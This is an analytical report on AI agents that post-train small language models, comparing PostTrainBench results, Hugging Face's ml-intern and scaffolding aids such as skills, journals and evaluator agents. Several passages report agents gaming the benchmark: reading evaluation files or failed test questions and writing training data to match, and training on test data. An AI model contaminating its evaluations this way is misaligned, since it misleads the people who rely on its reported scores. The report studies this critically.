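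Version 1.2 is harder to compare. *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its leaderboard as of 5 November, with results for Qwen3-4B only. Version 1.2 drops BFCL and scales up the weights of the other six tests to make up the difference. The paper doesn't explain the removal, but BFCL had become close to pass or fail. In version 1.1, Opus 4.8 averaged 91% with the smaller Qwen model and 0% with the larger one.

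Leaving BFCL out of GPT-5.6 Sol's version 1.1 results for Qwen3-4B and applying the new weights gives 36.9%, which allows a rough comparison with the newest agents:

| Test (Qwen3-4B only) | Untrained | GPT-5.6 Sol, version 1.1 | GPT-6 Astra, version 1.2 | Fable 5.1, version 1.2 | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 21.0 | 25.3 | 53.3 |
| GPQA | 13.4 | 34.0 | 38.4 | 37.5 | 44.6 |
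| HealthBench | 13.4 | 27.1 | 43.1 | 53.9 | 52.7 |
| HumanEval | 36.6 | 82.6 | 84.5 | 81.1 | 77.4 |
| GSM8K | 41.9 | 80.1 | 92.5 | 91.0 | 93.8 |
| ArenaHard-Writing | 3.4 | 32.9 | 89.3 | 93.7 | 86.8 |
| Overall | 15.5 | 36.9 | 50.8 | 53.7 | 61.2 |

Anthropic's Fable 5.1, in Claude Code, leads the copied leaderboard. It scores 7.5 points below Alibaba's own instruction-tuned model overall but beats it on three of the six tests. Any comparison of 53.7% with 36.23% has to allow for the change of tests and the restriction to Qwen3-4B, the base model on which agents usually score highest. The changes in version 1.2 may also have shifted scores. Kimi K3's score on the same six tests would be about 41.7% under version 1.1, compared with 39.0% under version 1.2.

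Even so, the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is large, and about two-thirds of it comes from creative writing and health conversations, two tests in which a language model grades the answers. Gao and colleagues found that the earlier Fable 5 used distillation on these same tests. The agent downloads a stronger open model, has it write answers and trains the small model on them with SFT, instead of looking for a good dataset. The rules allow this as long as the stronger model runs on the agent's own machine. Gao and colleagues worry that it lets an agent raise its score with a fairly simple trick. Distillation is also a standard industrial technique, and choosing it was a better decision than most agents made in March, but part of the score then depends on how good the available open models are.

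Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra is less certain. On a single base model, each AIME question is worth 0.8 points of the overall score, so its 2.9-point lead amounts to fewer than four questions.

### How often a training attempt helps

Gao and colleagues also ran several agents on the 28 tasks and counted how many training attempts improved the model. Their scores aren't official because they used a GPU less powerful than an H100, downloaded useful datasets in advance, and added post-training instructions to Codex CLI.

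| Agent | Overall score | Training attempts | Attempts that improved the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 26.2 | 586 | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.8 | 522 | 21% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29.5 | 140 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.4 | 202 | 49% |

The agents that made the most attempts had the lowest scores. GPT-5.4 favoured quick experiments, such as training a LoRA adapter on a few hundred examples. It also often left the end-of-sequence setting unchanged. This setting specifies which token marks the end of an answer. If it's wrong, the trained model keeps writing after it has answered, which a person would notice by reading a few outputs.

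Smaller open models struggled to complete any training. Qwen3.5-9B finished at least one training run in only 10 of the 28 tasks and improved the base model in one. Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned it on records of successful post-training runs by stronger agents, after which it improved the base model in 15 tasks. The same fine-tuning raised the overall score of a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 13.1% to 30.0%.

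Zheng and colleagues did something similar with GLM-5.3, a much stronger open model, using 350 records of complete experiments. They had a language model judge each decision and excluded the poor ones from the loss, but kept them in the context so that GLM-5.3 could still see what had gone wrong. GLM-5.3's version 1.2 score for Qwen3-4B rose from 36.6% to 48.2%, compared with 45.6% after training on the same records without removing the poor decisions. The records include material related to HumanEval, but HumanEval contributed only about half a point to the gain. These agents still choose the data and method during a run, but part of their judgement now comes from whoever selected the records.

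### Who made each decision

| Decision | Who made it in PostTrainBench |
|---|---|
| 1. Goal and measure | Rank and colleagues |
| 2. Base model | Rank and colleagues |
| 3. Data | agent, without the test questions |
| 4. Method | agent, almost always SFT at launch |
| 5. Hardware and hyperparameters | Rank and colleagues chose the GPU; agent set everything else |
| 6. Running and repairing | agent |
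| 7. Evaluation | Rank and colleagues supplied the test; agent decided when to run it and on how many questions |
| 8. Accepting or stopping | Rank and colleagues set the ten-hour limit; agent decided when to stop and which version to submit |

The agent has more control here than in any of the earlier demonstrations, and no one reviews its plans. In Hugging Face's tutorial, Claude had to show the user the estimated time and cost before submitting a job. If the Gemma run had required this too, someone who knew about the ten-hour limit would have seen the fifteen-hour estimate.

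## What did Hugging Face's ml-intern achieve when it chose its own data?

In the December tutorials, the person picked the dataset and the agent turned it into a training job. In April 2026 Hugging Face released ml-intern, an agent that does more of the work. The user describes the model they want, and the agent finds or creates suitable data. In the best-known launch demonstration, ml-intern raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test also used in PostTrainBench, from about 10% to 32% in under ten hours. Roughly two-thirds of that gain could come from teaching the model to answer in the required format, and some of the rest may be luck.

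### How ml-intern works

Like Claude Code, ml-intern is a scaffold. CodeDocs Vault's *Agent Core Deep Dive*, a walkthrough of the code, lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the configured model, and users can choose another with a command-line option. ml-intern differs from a general coding agent mainly because Hugging Face chose its tools and instructions for machine learning. Some tools search research papers, datasets, Hugging Face's documentation and code on GitHub. Others create a sandbox for testing code and launch training on Hugging Face Jobs.

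Aymeric Roucher, in *ml-intern*, the launch announcement on the website Product Hunt, describes the intended way of working:

1. The agent looks for papers on the task, reads them and follows their citations to other papers.
2. It collects the datasets that those papers used, inspects them and reformats them before training.
3. It trains the model, using Hugging Face Jobs if the user has no GPU.
4. It reads the evaluation results, works out what went wrong and trains again.

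Hugging Face wrote much of this procedure into the agent's instructions. Co-founder Thomas Wolf says the agent's prompt is to begin by searching Hugging Face's collection for the best approach. The agent also has a skill with instructions for surveying the state of the art in a field.

ml-intern uses a standard agent loop. According to the project's README, Hugging Face's *ML Intern*, the loop runs for at most 300 steps by default, and users can change the limit. The Gemma run took 104 turns, so the default leaves room for a long session.

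Ten hours of logs and papers won't fit in a language model's context, so at about 170,000 tokens the software has the model write a summary. CodeDocs Vault reports that the software keeps the general instructions, the user's first message and the last five messages word for word, and replaces everything in between with the summary. The results of early training runs stay in the context only if the summary includes them, so an agent on its tenth run could repeat a setting that failed on the second.

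Before each call to the language model, a separate check looks for repeated tool calls in the last 30 messages. If it finds three consecutive identical calls, or a sequence of two to five calls that occurs twice in a row, it adds a message telling the agent to stop and try a fundamentally different strategy. The calls have to match exactly, including their arguments, so the check misses an agent that launches five useless training runs with slightly different learning rates.

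By default, the user has to approve each GPU job, though a request given as a single command skips this step.

### How much of the GPQA gain is science?

The GPQA demonstration uses the same base model, test and time limit as one of PostTrainBench's 28 tasks. The agent started from the paper that introduced GPQA and followed its citations to two training datasets, OpenScience and NemoTron-CrossThink. It added seven selections, filtered by difficulty, from ARC, SciQ and MMLU, which are collections of multiple-choice questions, the first two on science. It then ran SFT twelve times. Wolf calls these runs ablations, which are experiments that change one part of a recipe at a time to see what it contributes.

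The scores from the launch mean little without some reference points, which come from Rank and colleagues and *TrainExplorer*:

| Qwen3-1.7B on GPQA | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained, according to Hugging Face | about 10% |
| Untrained, in PostTrainBench's results | 14.1% |
| Trained by Claude Code, according to Hugging Face | 23.0% |
| Random guessing among four options | 25% |
| Untrained, with worked examples in the prompt | 26.0% |
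| Trained by ml-intern | 32% |
| Alibaba's instruction-tuned version | 35.5% |

The untrained model scores below 25% because many of its replies are in the wrong format. If it guesses at random when it uses the right format, a score of 14.1% means about 56% of its replies are in that format. Training that fixed the format of the other 44% would raise the score to 25% without teaching the model any science.

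The untrained model scored 26.0% with worked examples, which supports this because guessing would score about the same. Format alone could therefore explain 15 to 16 of the 22 points gained from Hugging Face's starting score of 10%, or 11 to 12 of the 18 points gained from 14.1%. Hugging Face doesn't explain why its starting score is below 14.1%. The agent may have tested the untrained model on only some of the 448 questions.

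The timing also fits. According to *HuggingFace ml-intern* (2026), a summary published on 22 April, the score passed 27.5% after just over three hours. The agent had gained more than 17 points by then, and it gained fewer than five in the rest of the run, when the model could improve only by answering more questions correctly.

The six or seven points above guessing are probably not all luck. On 448 questions, a model that guesses has a standard error of about two points, so 32% is more than three standard errors above 25%. But the agent had twelve versions to choose from, and PostTrainBench's rules allow it to choose by test score. If all twelve had a true accuracy of 28.5% and their errors were independent, the best would score about 32% on average. The versions probably got many of the same questions right, which would make this effect smaller. The science the model learned therefore added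 somewhere from two or three points to six, compared with a gap of 9.5 points between the untrained model with worked examples and Alibaba's version.

Roucher writes that the agent "trained the best model for scientific reasoning". This is wrong even among models of this size, because Alibaba's own version of Qwen3-1.7B scores higher.

### Was it better than Claude Code?

Claude Code's model scored 22.99%, or 103 correct answers, while guessing would give 112 on average. The model had probably learned the format and little else. The nine-point gap between the two agents' models is about three standard errors, so chance variation in the questions alone is unlikely to explain it.

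An agent's score also varies between attempts. In PostTrainBench's launch results, Rank and colleagues reported a standard deviation of 5.8 points for the GPQA scores of Claude Code with Opus 4.6. Hugging Face reports one score for ml-intern and Claude Code's best score, but not how many attempts Claude Code made. It also doesn't say which language model either agent used, so the gap between their scores could partly reflect a difference between models. In the results that *TrainExplorer* reproduces, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 reached 29.3% on this task, within three points of ml-intern.

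The hardware may have differed too. PostTrainBench gives each agent one H100, while ml-intern can launch several Hugging Face jobs at the same time, which could give it much more compute in the same ten hours. Neither Wolf nor Roucher says which GPUs ml-intern used for the twelve runs.

An independent test could help show whether ml-intern's 32% on GPQA with Qwen3-1.7B holds up. *TrainExplorer* compares thirteen combinations of agent and language model on PostTrainBench, including several systems designed for post-training, but it doesn't include ml-intern. The highest GPQA score for Qwen3-1.7B in that comparison is 32.1%, so ml-intern's result would be near the top if it were confirmed.

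### The HealthBench claim

Hugging Face's second headline result is that ml-intern "beat Codex on HealthBench by 60%". Hugging Face doesn't name the base model or give either agent's score, so it is unclear whether 60% means percentage points or a relative increase.

The "+60%" that Roucher reports for ml-intern on HealthBench is almost certainly a relative increase. In PostTrainBench's launch results, agents running in Codex CLI averaged between 8.9% and 17.8% on its version of HealthBench. Adding 60 points would give 69% to 78%, far above the 52.7% of the best of the four developers' instruction-tuned models. A relative increase of 60% gives about 14% to 28%, a gain of five to eleven points. Roucher also writes "+22 pts" for GPQA in the same sentence as "+60%" for HealthBench. Even 28% would be modest, since worked examples in the prompt raised the untrained models to 19.1% on average.

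ml-intern inspected the existing health datasets, judged them too poor to use and wrote a script that generated 1,100 examples. These covered emergencies, hedging (expressing the right amount of uncertainty) and conversations in several languages. It then repeated the examples 50 times, which produced 55,000 training examples but added no new information. A small model that sees the same reply 50 times may memorise the wording instead of learning how to respond to a worried patient.

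Wolf advises readers to check this result for overfitting. If the model had only memorised the 1,100 replies, it would score badly on the test's new conversations. A bigger concern is that the examples may have followed the test too closely. Two of their topics, emergencies and hedging, are also themes HealthBench uses to sort its conversations. When another agent, Kimi K2.5, read HealthBench's evaluation files and wrote training data to match their themes and grading criteria, Rank and colleagues counted it as contamination. Hugging Face doesn't explain how ml-intern chose its topics, so it's unclear whether it did something similar or simply thought of the obvious categories.

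### Competition mathematics, and six small models

In the third launch demonstration, ml-intern wrote a GRPO program for competition mathematics and ran it on A100 GPUs. The average reward rose and then collapsed, and the agent tried variations until it found settings that kept training stable. Most agents in PostTrainBench's launch results never attempted RL, so this is some evidence that ml-intern can use a wider range of methods. The stable reward shows that the training program works, but Wolf and Roucher report no test score for the finished model, so it is unclear whether training helped it solve more problems it hadn't seen.

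By October, people could use ml-intern in HuggingChat, Hugging Face's chat website, without installing anything. *The model that didn't exist, so you made it yourself* (Sharma and Abid, 2026), a post on the company's blog, describes a project with a practical purpose instead of a benchmark to beat. Qwen-Image 2.1, an image generator, comes with a 9-billion-parameter model that rewrites users' prompts. The rewriter needs about 20 GB of memory and produces thousands of tokens of reasoning before it writes a paragraph, so the user asked ml-intern for a smaller one.

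The agent asked for a budget before spending anything and ran a small test before the full job. The 9-billion-parameter model labelled 8,797 example requests, which were used to train a 0.8-billion-parameter model. The new model runs on an ordinary processor and uses about a quarter as many tokens. The whole project cost $16 in computing, and the user had the model the next day. The user then made five more models the same way.

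Sharma and Abid report that 99.7% of the small model's replies are valid. As with GPQA, this figure measures only the form of the reply, so a valid rewrite can still be a bad prompt. Judging quality would require comparing the images that the two models' prompts produce.

The data was also easy to choose because the user asked for a smaller copy of an existing model, and the best source of training examples for that is the existing model itself. The agent didn't have to search the literature or choose between datasets of uncertain quality, as it had to for GPQA.

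### Who made each decision

| Decision | GPQA, April | HealthBench, April |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal and measure | Hugging Face's staff, apparently following PostTrainBench | Hugging Face's staff |
| 2. Base model | Hugging Face's staff | not reported |
| 3. Data | ml-intern, with instructions to search papers and datasets first | ml-intern, which rejected the existing datasets and generated its own |
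| 4. Method | ml-intern chose SFT | not reported |
| 5. Hardware and hyperparameters | ml-intern tried twelve variants; GPUs not reported | ml-intern repeated each example 50 times; the rest not reported |
| 6. Running and repairing | ml-intern | ml-intern |
| 7. Evaluation | existing test; ml-intern read the results | existing test; ml-intern read the results |
| 8. Accepting or stopping | ml-intern, within ten hours; staff chose what to publish | not reported; staff chose what to publish |

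In the GPQA run, ml-intern had far more control over the data than Codex did in the December tutorial. But Hugging Face had instructed it to consult the literature, and through the papers it read, it found datasets that others had prepared for training models to reason. The agent only selected, filtered and combined them.

The tooling explains less of the HealthBench decision, because the agent had instructions to look for existing resources and decided they weren't good enough. Agents can choose to write their own data without a specialised scaffold, however. Rank and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, with no skill to guide it, also wrote its own health conversations when it trained Gemma-3-4B for the same test.

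## How much of the result comes from the tooling?

Differences in language model or hardware could explain part of ml-intern's lead over Claude Code. In 2026, several groups made cleaner comparisons by giving the same language model the same tasks with different tooling. Most used PostTrainBench, where untrained models score 7.5% and instruction-tuned ones 51.1%. Better tooling usually added zero to seven points, and twelve in one case.

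### Labour, know-how and feedback

Tooling can do part of the work, give the agent knowledge that experienced people have, or measure how well the agent's latest model performs. The end-of-sequence fault, which makes a trained model keep generating text after its answer, illustrates the difference between these three kinds of help.

*Pioneer Agent* (2026) deals with this fault by giving an agent ready-made functions that call Tinker. One of them, `train`, takes a dataset, a base model and four settings, runs the whole training loop and saves the weights. The functions also apply the model's own chat template, leave the user's words out of the loss and cut off answers when a base model doesn't stop. A skill could instead include an instruction to check the setting before training. A third option is to have a program or a second agent read some of the trained model's answers and report if they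 run on too long.

Skills often mix written rules with scripts that do the work.

### The same model in two scaffolds

Rank and colleagues ran three language models in their developers' own scaffolds and again in OpenCode:

| Language model | Developer's scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 19.7% (Codex CLI) | 7.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% (Gemini CLI) | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1% (Claude Code) | 17.3% |

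The figures for the developers' scaffolds are averages of three runs, while those for OpenCode are single runs. If OpenCode runs vary as much as the others, the differences have standard errors of about 2.9, 2.8 and 5.2 points. Only the gap for Codex Max is clearly larger than chance would produce. The near-tie for Opus 4.5 is weak evidence that the two scaffolds are equally good, because it could easily occur even if one were really five points better. OpenCode was cheaper, though, at about $250 in model fees compared with $420 for Claude Code.

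In OpenCode, Codex Max did worse on nearly every benchmark. The models it trained there beat the untrained models only on GPQA. On HumanEval they scored 5.8%, compared with 12.8% for the untrained models and 32.0% for the models Codex Max trained in Codex CLI. Rank and colleagues don't explain the drop. OpenAI develops both Codex Max and Codex CLI, so the model may be used to that scaffold's tools and handle others badly. It may also have stopped early.

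A good scaffold doesn't rescue a weak model. Qwen3 Max scored 7.4% in Claude Code, ten points below Opus 4.5 in the same scaffold.

### A journal, a skill library and a second agent

Scaffolds differ in many ways at once, so a comparison between them can't show which kind of help matters. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, kept Claude Code and Opus 4.6 and added three things:

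- **An experiment journal.** The agent records its plans, results and lessons in a log, which it can consult after the early part of the session has dropped out of its context.
- **A skill library.** The team collected 908 documents, about 937,000 words, from the documentation, recipes and bug reports of open-source training software. They condensed these into a 60-page wiki and then into skills of about 1,200 words each, covering known pitfalls, data formats and faults in RL runs.
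- **An evaluator agent.** When the main agent asks for an evaluation, a second copy of Claude Code runs the test, reads the trained model's answers, and sends back a short diagnosis with suggestions.

The agent trained Qwen3-1.7B for GSM8K, HumanEval and AIME 2025, with ten hours and four A800 GPUs for each run. Lim and colleagues ran every version three times and averaged the three tests. The untrained model averages 5.44 and Alibaba's instruction-tuned version 62.83, so the gap is 57.39 points. The share of it that an agent closes is:

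```
gap closed = (agent's average − 5.44) / (62.83 − 5.44)

Opus 4.6 alone:       (33.34 − 5.44) / 57.39 = 48.6%
with all three aids:  (48.55 − 5.44) / 57.39 = 75.1%
```

They then took away one aid at a time:

| Version | GSM8K | HumanEval | Average with AIME | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 alone | 64.7 | 32.0 | 33.34 | 48.6% |
| All three aids | 77.3 | 62.8 | 48.55 | 75.1% |
| No journal | 74.5 | 50.2 | 43.05 | 65.5% |
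| No skill library | 73.1 | 54.5 | 43.64 | 66.6% |
| No evaluator | 68.2 | 42.6 | 38.04 | 56.8% |
| Instruction-tuned | 88.7 | 66.5 | 62.83 | 100% |

About two-thirds of the improvement comes from HumanEval, where the score nearly doubled. With three runs each, the 30.8-point gain there has a standard error of about seven points, so it is unlikely to be luck. The 12.6-point gain on GSM8K is about twice its standard error. On AIME, the averages imply a gain of about two points, which is less than one extra problem out of 30.

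Removing the evaluator caused the largest loss. The three losses add up to 36.4 percentage points of the gap, but the aids together gained only 26.5, so the aids must depend on one another. For example, the journal stores the evaluator's diagnoses. The 75.1% therefore can't be divided among the aids. The evidence for the skill library is also weaker than the table suggests, because removing it lowered the HumanEval score by 8.3 points, with a standard error of about five.

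The evaluator helped by reading the answers carefully in a separate context and summarizing what it found in a few lines. Its scores added little, since the main agent could run the test itself at any time. Opus 4.6 could have done the same reading in its own session, but long logs fill up the context, and an agent working against a clock tends to look at the score and move on. The agent with the full set of aids also used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens as the agent alone, so some of the gain may come from extra model time. Lim and colleagues include no version that uses the extra tokens without the aids.

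A more serious doubt is that the evaluator reads answers to the same questions that decide the final score, so its suggestions may fit the training to those questions. Rank and colleagues counted a similar practice as contamination when Opus 4.6 looked up which BFCL questions its model had failed and wrote training examples for them. Lim and colleagues report no scores on questions that the evaluator hadn't seen.

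The agent consulted its skills 18 to 60 times per run but never wrote a new one, although one of them explained how. At Sionic AI, a researcher has to tell Claude to write a new skill. The aids also did not make the agent more willing to change its training method.

The results come from one small base model, three tests and an older agent. Lim and colleagues first tried Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but found that the agents' scores varied too much between runs or that the agents trained on test data.

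### AutoTrainess: a procedure for every step

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, went further and wrote a procedure for the whole job. A general instruction file tells the agent to define the task, test the untrained model, try simple improvements and only then search for outside methods. Each attempt has to pass through five skills:

1. **Plan.** The agent names the main problem in the last results, one objective and a measure of success.
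2. **Data.** It looks at how the test formats its questions and answers, builds training examples in the same form, and checks them for errors and leaked test questions. If the examples are bad it rebuilds them, and if the source is unsuitable it picks another.
3. **Train.** It must use LlamaFactory, an open-source training program, through a ready-made script. SFT has to train all the weights and start with a small trial run. RL is allowed only if recent results justify it.
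4. **Evaluate.** It runs the real test, saves 15 random answers with their scores, and classifies each main failure as a problem of data, training or format.
5. **Log.** It writes down the settings, the result, the likely cause and the next step.

Some of these rules address faults described earlier, such as the Gemma agent's oversized first run. Others are less strict than they look. The evaluation skill requires at least 32 questions to compare two models, but a score of 50% on 32 questions has a standard error of almost nine points.

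Yu and colleagues tested the procedure on all 28 PostTrainBench tasks, using an H20, a less powerful GPU than the H100:

| Language model and scaffold | Plain agent | With AutoTrainess | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Codex CLI | 23.21 | 26.94 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4, OpenCode | 19.71 | 23.35 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenCode | 12.13 | 19.58 | 7.5 |

They report no repeated runs. In Rank and colleagues' launch results, GPT-5.4 had a standard deviation of 2.4 points between runs, which would give the difference between two single runs a standard error of 3.4 points. Perhaps only the last row is convincing by itself. But all three rows show a gain, and the average gain of 4.9 points has a standard error of about two, so the skills probably help.

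Nearly all of the gain for GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI comes from BFCL (74.0% to 96.8%) and GPQA (21.7% to 29.2%). A wrong answer format lowers scores most on these two tests, and 21.7% on GPQA is below random guessing. HumanEval and AIME scores fell slightly. DeepSeek also gained in another way. Without the skills, its score matched the untrained model's to the last digit in 8 of the 24 tasks other than AIME, probably because it often submitted no usable model. With the skills, the scores matched in 4.

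The instruction file also includes a rule that the agent "must not stop for any reason" unless it reaches a set target, and PostTrainBench has no such target. Agents that quit early tend to score lower, so this rule might account for some of the improvement. Yu and colleagues don't say whether the plain agents got a similar instruction.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the skills. Plain GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI scored 23.2% in Yu and colleagues' test, 20.2% in the launch results and 19.0% in version 1.1 of the benchmark, mostly because its BFCL score varied between 24% and 74%. The results table in *TrainExplorer* lists AutoTrainess's 26.94% alongside the 19.0%. The difference is almost eight points, about twice the gain Yu and colleagues measured.

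### What happens when one skill is missing

Yu and colleagues removed the skills one group at a time, using GPT-5.4 on the seven tasks for Qwen3-4B:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| All skills | 32.6 |
| No data skill | 29.1 |
| No planning or logging skill | 24.1 |
| No evaluation skill | 24.0 |
| No training skill | 20.2 |
| Plain agent, no skills | 26.7 |

Three of the four partial versions score below the plain agent, though all four would score between 26.7 and 32.6 if each skill helped independently. One possible reason is that the skills depend on each other, so an agent following a five-step chain with a step missing may do worse than one using its own approach. Noise is another possible reason. A score on one base model averages a quarter as many tasks, so its standard deviation is roughly twice as large, and the difference between two versions has a standard error of nearly seven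 points. Only the loss from removing the training skill is close to twice that error.

The counts of failed commands are firmer evidence, because each run contains many commands. With all the skills, 7.6% of evaluation commands failed. The share rose to 22.8% without the evaluation skill, and to 19.6% without planning and logging, as the agent lost track of which model to test and which server was running. Removing the training skill left training failures unchanged but raised evaluation failures to 12.0%. That skill's script saved models in predictable places, and without it the agent sometimes pointed the test at the wrong files.

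Agents sometimes got better results by not following the skills. In one creative-writing run, the agent switched from training all the weights to LoRA, which the training skill forbids, and the score went up.

### Do stronger models still need the instructions?

Gao and colleagues added post-training instructions, the AutoTrainess skills, to Codex CLI. With them, GPT-5.5 scored 27.8%, compared with 27.2% for the plain agent on the official leaderboard. GLM-5.2 scored 29.5% with the skills in Codex CLI and 31.7% without them in Claude Code. Neither comparison is controlled, since Gao and colleagues' setup differed from the official one and the GLM-5.2 scores come from different scaffolds. Still, neither shows a gain like the 7.5 points that DeepSeek-V4-Flash got. A skill that tells a model to check its data format helps less if the model already does so.

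Other tooling has helped GLM-5.2 more. In *TrainExplorer*'s comparison, the model scored 31.70% in plain Claude Code, 32.86% in a system that repeatedly proposes changes, trains and evaluates, and 39.02% in the paper's own system. In the paper's system, a planning agent selects candidate methods and data sources from a library of more than 300 research papers on post-training. Three other agents propose a change, carry it out and judge the result. Each attempt changes only one component of the data or training, so that a change in the score has one likely cause. On Qwen3-1.7B, the full system scored 37.8%, compared with 32.5% without the planning stage and 34.2% without the one-change rule.

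About 3.3 of the 7.3 points gained over plain Claude Code come from BFCL, but scores on the other six tests also rose. The library covers seven fields that correspond to PostTrainBench's seven tests, so the system may do less well on a task that its builders didn't anticipate. AutoTrainess has a milder version of this problem, because its data skill tells the agent to look for files with the names that such benchmarks use.

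*TrainExplorer* also lists a score of 33.4% for GLM-4.7 with ANDES, a tool that helps an agent write training data. At PostTrainBench's launch, GLM-4.7 in OpenCode scored 7.5%, the same as the untrained models. If ANDES caused the whole rise, this would be the largest effect of tooling by far, but the scaffold and possibly the benchmark version also differ, so the two scores don't show how much the tool contributed.

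Better models have overtaken some of this work. GPT-5.6 Sol in plain Codex CLI scores 36.2%, nine points above GPT-5.4 with AutoTrainess.

### What skills save, and what agents cost

Skills can reduce an agent's effort even when they don't improve the result. *PithTrain* (2026), a paper on software for training mixture-of-experts models, describes a small controlled test in which an agent checked that a change to the software was correct and measured its speed. The agent did each task three times with a skill for it and three times without. The researchers also deleted the skills from the project's version history so that the agent couldn't find them there. The tasks fixed the number of training runs, so GPU time hardly changed, but the agent needed substantially less effort with the skills.

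Giving an agent freedom can also be expensive. *LLMZero* (2026) describes a fixed program that searches for good RL settings by calling a language model with set prompts, and compares it with a Claude Opus 4.6 agent that has eight skills and free use of tools. The agent's fees were $635 to $1,146 per task, and 73 times the program's overall, because the agent has to keep its whole conversation in context. It completed only six to nine rounds of training, while the program had a budget of 16, so the experiment can't show which would do better with equal resources.

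### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to compare the same agent with and without a managed training service. *Pioneer Agent* comes close, since its functions hide most of Tinker's details, but it does not compare its agent with one that rents a GPU and writes the training loop itself. *MinT* (2026) describes a service with the same kind of interface as Tinker. The service keeps the base models loaded and records which version of the adapter produced each answer, so the caller doesn't have to keep track. *MinT* does not measure how much better an agent does when a service takes over this work.

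Lim and colleagues' supplementary runs allow a rough estimate. They timed GPT-5.2 in Codex CLI over three runs lasting 28.4 hours in total:

| Activity | Share of time |
|---|---|
| Training | 61.8% |
| Evaluation | 12.9% |
| Inspection and debugging | 9.7% |
| Idle or unclassified | 9.4% |
| Data processing | 3.6% |
| Merging and exporting models | 2.6% |

A managed service could take over the exporting and some of the debugging, which together make up about 12% of the time, or a little over an hour of a ten-hour run. Saving an hour wouldn't change the score much. A service could also shorten the training by using more GPUs, but then the agent would have more hardware as well as less work.

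Some runs went much worse than the average. In one of Lim and colleagues' preliminary runs, Fable 5 spent about 72% of its time finding out why training was slow. That left 83 minutes for training and evaluation, and the model it was training didn't reliably improve. GLM-5.2 finished only 24 of 32 training launches, and it repeatedly ran out of GPU memory in one run. On Tinker, Thinking Machines is responsible for speed and memory. A managed service would probably help more by preventing such failures than by saving time in an ordinary run.

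### Who made each decision

| Decision | AutoTrainess | Journal, skills and evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal and measure | Rank and colleagues' benchmark | Lim and colleagues, using the same benchmark |
| 2. Base model | Rank and colleagues' benchmark | Lim and colleagues |
| 3. Data | agent, after checks that the skill requires | agent, with suggestions from the evaluator |
| 4. Method | skill prefers SFT on all the weights; agent sometimes departed from it | agent |
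| 5. Hardware and hyperparameters | Yu and colleagues chose the GPU and the training program; agent set the rest | Lim and colleagues chose the GPUs; agent set the rest |
| 6. Running and repairing | agent, through the skill's scripts | agent, with the skills for reference |
| 7. Evaluation | existing test; skill sets the minimum sample and the report | existing test; evaluator ran it and interpreted the answers |
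| 8. Accepting or stopping | instruction file forbids stopping early; agent chose the model | ten-hour limit; agent chose the model |

People wrote the know-how in both systems, either directly as rules or as the documents from which Lim and colleagues distilled their skills. The evaluator's contribution is harder to attribute. Lim and colleagues decided to include an evaluator, but its diagnoses came from Opus 4.6, the same language model that did the training. Removing the evaluator hurt results more than removing any other aid, and what it added was a further round of the model's own judgement, which the agent had not used on its own.

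## Do agents change course when a method is failing?

In the records of 1,338 PostTrainBench runs that Lim and colleagues published in August 2026, agents almost never changed their training method once they had started. To explain this, they set up HumanEval runs with a journal, skills and an evaluator, which read the trained model's answers and advised the agent. In 11 of the 14 evaluation rounds of one run, the evaluator advised the agent to stop SFT and try RL. The agent wrote the RL program but never ran it, and trained fourteen versions of the model with SFT.

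### Strategy, execution and the switch rate

Lim and colleagues separate the strategy of a training run from its execution. The strategy is the training algorithm, the kind of data (downloaded, generated by the agent, or a mixture) and the stages, such as SFT alone or SFT followed by RL. SFT on all the weights and SFT with LoRA count as different algorithms. Everything else, including the learning rate, data formatting and bug fixes, is execution.

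The switch rate is the share of consecutive pairs of training runs in which the strategy changes. In the Gemma run, Opus 4.5 trained three times, always using SFT with LoRA on the same downloaded dataset. The strategy did not change in either pair, so the switch rate is zero.

If an agent never leaves its first strategy, its shortfall splits into two parts:

```
best possible score − agent's score
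    = (best possible score − best score with the first strategy)   strategy gap
    + (best score with the first strategy − agent's score)         execution gap
```

Suppose the best possible score within the budget is 80, careful SFT could reach 65, and an agent that uses only SFT reaches 50. The strategy gap is then the 15 points between 80 and 65, and the execution gap is the 15 points between 65 and 50. Better SFT settings could close only the execution gap.

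The results for the three scaffolds were:

| Scaffold | Runs | Most common first method | Strategy changes between successive training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 575 | SFT on all weights (71.9%) | 54 of 1,203 (4.5%) |
| Codex CLI | 369 | LoRA or similar (89.5%) | 15 of 943 (1.6%) |
| OpenCode | 394 | SFT on all weights (66.4%) | 5 of 1,411 (0.4%) |
| All | 1,338 | | 74 of 3,557 (2.1%) |

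The first method tried depended more on the agent than on the task. For every combination of test and base model, Claude Code was more likely than Codex to train all the weights and less likely to use LoRA or a similar method. The data don't show whether this difference comes from the scaffold or the language model inside it.

The counting rules understate the switch rate somewhat. They count replacing one downloaded dataset with a completely different one as execution, not as a switch. Lim and colleagues could also identify the kind of data used in both runs for only 1,401 pairs. The 38 data changes they found are 2.7% of those pairs. Adding the 35 algorithm changes, which are 1.0% of all pairs, brings the total closer to 4%. That is still low, since an agent that trained six times and switched once would have a switch rate of 20%.

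Claude Code switched methods more often on tasks where its models scored poorly. It switched in about 11% of pairs on AIME and creative writing, where its models averaged 5% and 14%, and never on BFCL, where they averaged 86%. Codex switched in 2.5% of pairs on AIME, although its models solved almost none of the problems.

### How reliable is the execution?

Lim and colleagues also conclude that agents execute post-training reliably, but according to their appendix, they could confirm that training started in only 900 of the 1,338 runs. They count training as started only if the log contains a command that began updating the weights, so writing a training script isn't enough.

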